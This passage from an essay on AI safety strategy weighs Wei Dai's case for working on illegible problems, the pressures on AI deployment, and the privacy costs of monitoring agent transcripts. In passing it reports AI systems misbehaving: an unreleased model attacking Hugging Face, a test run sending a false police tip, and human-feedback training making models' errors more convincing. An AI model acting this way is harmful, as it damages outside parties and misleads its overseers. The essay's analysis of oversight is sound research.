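Dai concludes that for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm. Dai considers making an illegible problem highly legible "almost as good as solving it".

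Dai gives models that help people build bioweapons as an example of a visible problem. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate, because people who don't see them tend to dismiss them. One candidate from the discussion of the post is gradual disempowerment, in which most people slowly lose influence over society even if AI systems do what their owners want. Some researchers find this danger obvious, while others think it would disappear if developers could control their systems.

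A simple model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose visible problem A will take ten years to solve, or five with extra effort, and researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving hidden problem B. Leaders either wait until every problem they can see is solved or deploy in year five regardless. The table gives the chance that both problems are solved by deployment.

| What researchers do | 90% chance that leaders wait | 50% chance | 20% chance |
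|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 59% | 33% | 13% |
| Solve A in five years | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Make B visible to leaders | 90% | 50% | 20% |

If leaders are very likely to wait, solving A early does harm, as Dai says. If the chance that they wait is 50%, solving A helps, but making B visible helps more. If the chance is 20%, solving A is easily the best choice. Under these assumptions, solving A early does harm only if the chance is above about 63%.

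### Whether leaders wait

Many of Dai's readers doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Events in 2026 gave the doubters more evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic believes companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The researcher also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which suggests that the leaders see the problem. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI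 announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic itself has written that without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure.

There is also some evidence for Dai's premise that visible problems delay deployment. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI's power and human control. Such worries support the premise if they keep models off the market.

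But the delay to Astra was short. On September 1, OpenAI said Astra had reached the "critical" threshold but would still be released broadly soon, with its strongest cybersecurity capabilities initially limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the model above, a one-month delay would add less than one percentage point to the chance of solving problem B. Losing such a short delay would do very little harm, so Astra gives safety researchers no good reason to avoid visible problems.

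Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. One of Dai's readers had warned that a catastrophe could begin during testing or training. The attack on Hugging Face later came mostly from a model that OpenAI had never released.

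Dai answers the doubters by replacing "legible problems" with problems that are likely to delay deployment. This makes the first premise true by definition, but the argument then covers far fewer problems. A reader gave the example of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. If Carlsmith improves the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, the models get better, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to have delayed a release because the document was mediocre.

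Following the advice is most worrying for the problems it still covers. One reader of the post decided to care slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Neglecting those protections gains time if leaders really would wait for them, but otherwise it results in a model that helps people make weapons.

### What else readers disputed

Some readers distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people should not do something plainly good because others will respond badly. The usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good". Dai replied that many people in AI safety accept an argument of the same form against making AI more capable, which also becomes dangerous only if someone deploys the result too early. This fairly answers the general suspicion, but it does not settle the factual question about leaders.

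A better objection is that visible problems are easier to work on. Researchers can study a fault in a real model, try a remedy and see whether it works, and what they learn may help with harder problems later. Dai attributes a version of this point to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, and responds that people should ask whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. But if nobody can yet test a problem, researchers can spend years on it without knowing whether they have made progress. Another reader suspected that many hidden problems have been neglected for good reason.

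One reader supported Dai's conclusion with a different argument, that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The main example was training on human feedback, which can make a model's answers more agreeable and, as Wen and colleagues found, its errors more convincing. Human approval plays the same role here as timber did in the forest example, and the effect doesn't depend on how leaders respond.

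The most practical idea in the discussion was to show leaders that their list of problems is incomplete. They don't have to understand every hidden problem to see that solving the visible ones isn't enough. For example, a board could ask how many of the serious faults found in the last three models were on anyone's list before testing began. If half were not, the board would have good reason to delay a new model even after staff had dealt with every known fault.

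### Records of agents and records of users

Making AI easier to read changes other people's decisions as well as those of leaders. Scott noted that legibility also helped states prevent rebellion, and compared it to beekeeping. Taking honey from an old straw hive usually meant driving off the bees and often destroyed the colony. In a modern hive, the honeycomb hangs in removable frames and a barrier keeps the queen away from the honey. The colony survives the harvest, but the beekeeper has much more control over it, and can inspect it, judge its production and enlarge or shrink the hive.

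A transcript that makes an agent legible usually makes its user legible too, because a monitor has to read the user's messages to judge whether the user authorised an action. If someone asks an agent to find a lawyer after an arrest, whoever holds the record needed to audit the agent can also learn about the arrest. Phone companies and websites already hold traces of such events, but a transcript can put them in one place, along with the person's own explanation of what they wanted. Police could similarly use a register that ties agents to customers to find out whose agents had visited a protest group's website.

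Making AI systems readable gives power to whoever can read the records or force someone to hand them over, such as the developer, an employer that pays for the agent, or a government. In the past, the cost of paying people to read limited surveillance in practice. AI monitors that let a company check a million agents would also let it, or a government, check a million users for other purposes.

Overseers often need much less than the full transcript. To catch agents that submit forms without permission, a company could record the website, the type of request and whether the user had approved it, but not what the user typed. It could encrypt the rest of the transcript, delete it after a few months, open it only to investigate a specific incident and record who looked. But someone searching for behaviour nobody has anticipated may need the text that the company left out.

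The conflict is much milder for tests and internal research, where the agents often have no outside user. The attack on Hugging Face and the false tip to the Philadelphia police both came from runs of this kind. Companies could keep those transcripts in full and let outside investigators read them, with little loss of privacy.

### Costs that better measures would remove

One way to tell whether a harm comes from legibility itself or only from a bad measure is to ask whether a more accurate measure would reduce it. A more accurate measure would have reduced the damage to the forests, and some foresters knew this. By the 1880s, they were warning that single-species planting in Germany led to disease and poor soil. In Sweden, the forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman wanted the highest possible timber yield and helped set up a national inventory of the forests. He accepted counting trees, but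 he also studied the soil and objected to ignoring it. In 1922 he called pure fir plantings on old beech land "abominations", and he recommended mixed species and different methods for different sites.

Leaked benchmark answers, minimal monitoring and vague plans are likewise faults of particular measures. Overseers can reduce the first problem with new questions, the second with planted errors and the third with reports of actual drills. Dai's problem would also disappear if leaders could see every danger, but they will only see some, and the first column of the table shows that progress on the visible dangers can leave everyone worse off.

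The drawback Kulveit describes comes partly from legibility itself. A company can avoid most of it by accepting a good track record in place of reasons, but a court often can't, because a defendant is entitled to reasons. The court may therefore have to choose an explainable method over a more accurate one that nobody can explain. Legibility can also reduce users' privacy. The more accurately a transcript shows why an agent acted, the more it tends to reveal about the person who gave the instructions, so protecting that person means keeping less of the transcript or letting fewer people read it.
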